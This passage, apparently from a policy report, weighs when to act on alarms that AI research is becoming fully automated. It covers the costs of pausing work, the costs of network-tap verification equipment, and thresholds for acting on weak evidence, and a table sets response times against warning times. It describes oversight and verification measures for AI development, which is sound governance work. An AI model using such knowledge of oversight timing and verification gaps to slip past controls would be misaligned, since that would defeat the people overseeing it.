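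The waste depends on how much work stops. Delaying pretraining for six weeks while other research continues costs a company much less than stopping all its research, but also postpones danger much less. Verification equipment is cheap by comparison. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of copying the traffic inside a data centre at about 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's total cost. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $20 million to $150 million, and the equipment can be used again for later alarms.

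Acting on weak evidence is justified when the response would do little harm and could be reversed. If missing a true alarm would do 50 times as much harm as responding to a false one, and responding would prevent all of that harm, then responding is worthwhile when the chance of a true alarm exceeds 2%. If missing it would do only ten times as much harm, the chance has to exceed 10%. An irreversible measure, such as destroying chips or dismantling a company, needs much stronger evidence, which would probably arrive later.

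### Response times against warning times

The table counts warning time from when the actor can read the signal. Governments and verification bodies usually get the signal later than the company does, so three years of warning for a company might be two and a half for a regulator. The entries for governments also assume that officials believe the signal and agree on what to do. "In time" means that the measure could be in place before full automation, though the deadline would be earlier if acceleration became self-sustaining before then.

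| Measure | Time needed | Three years' warning | One year's warning | Three months' warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company shuts down its own training service | About a day | In time | In time | In time |
| Company improves security before a new training run | At least six weeks | In time | In time | Perhaps |
| Government withdraws a model from sale under existing powers | Days or weeks | In time | In time | In time, but internal research can continue |
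| Government passes a new law limiting automated research | About two to four years | Perhaps | Too late | Too late |
| Government uses a law and thresholds already in force | Weeks | In time | In time | Probably in time |
| Inspectors count chips, with access already agreed | Can start at once | In time | In time | In time for a first count |
| States install first external verification devices | Several months, plus negotiation | In time | Perhaps | Too late |
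| States can verify rules on data-centre computing with confidence | A few years, perhaps five | Perhaps | Too late | Too late |
| Chip makers add new verification features to chips | Several years | Probably too late | Too late | Too late |
| States switch on tested devices already in data centres | Days or weeks | In time | In time | In time |
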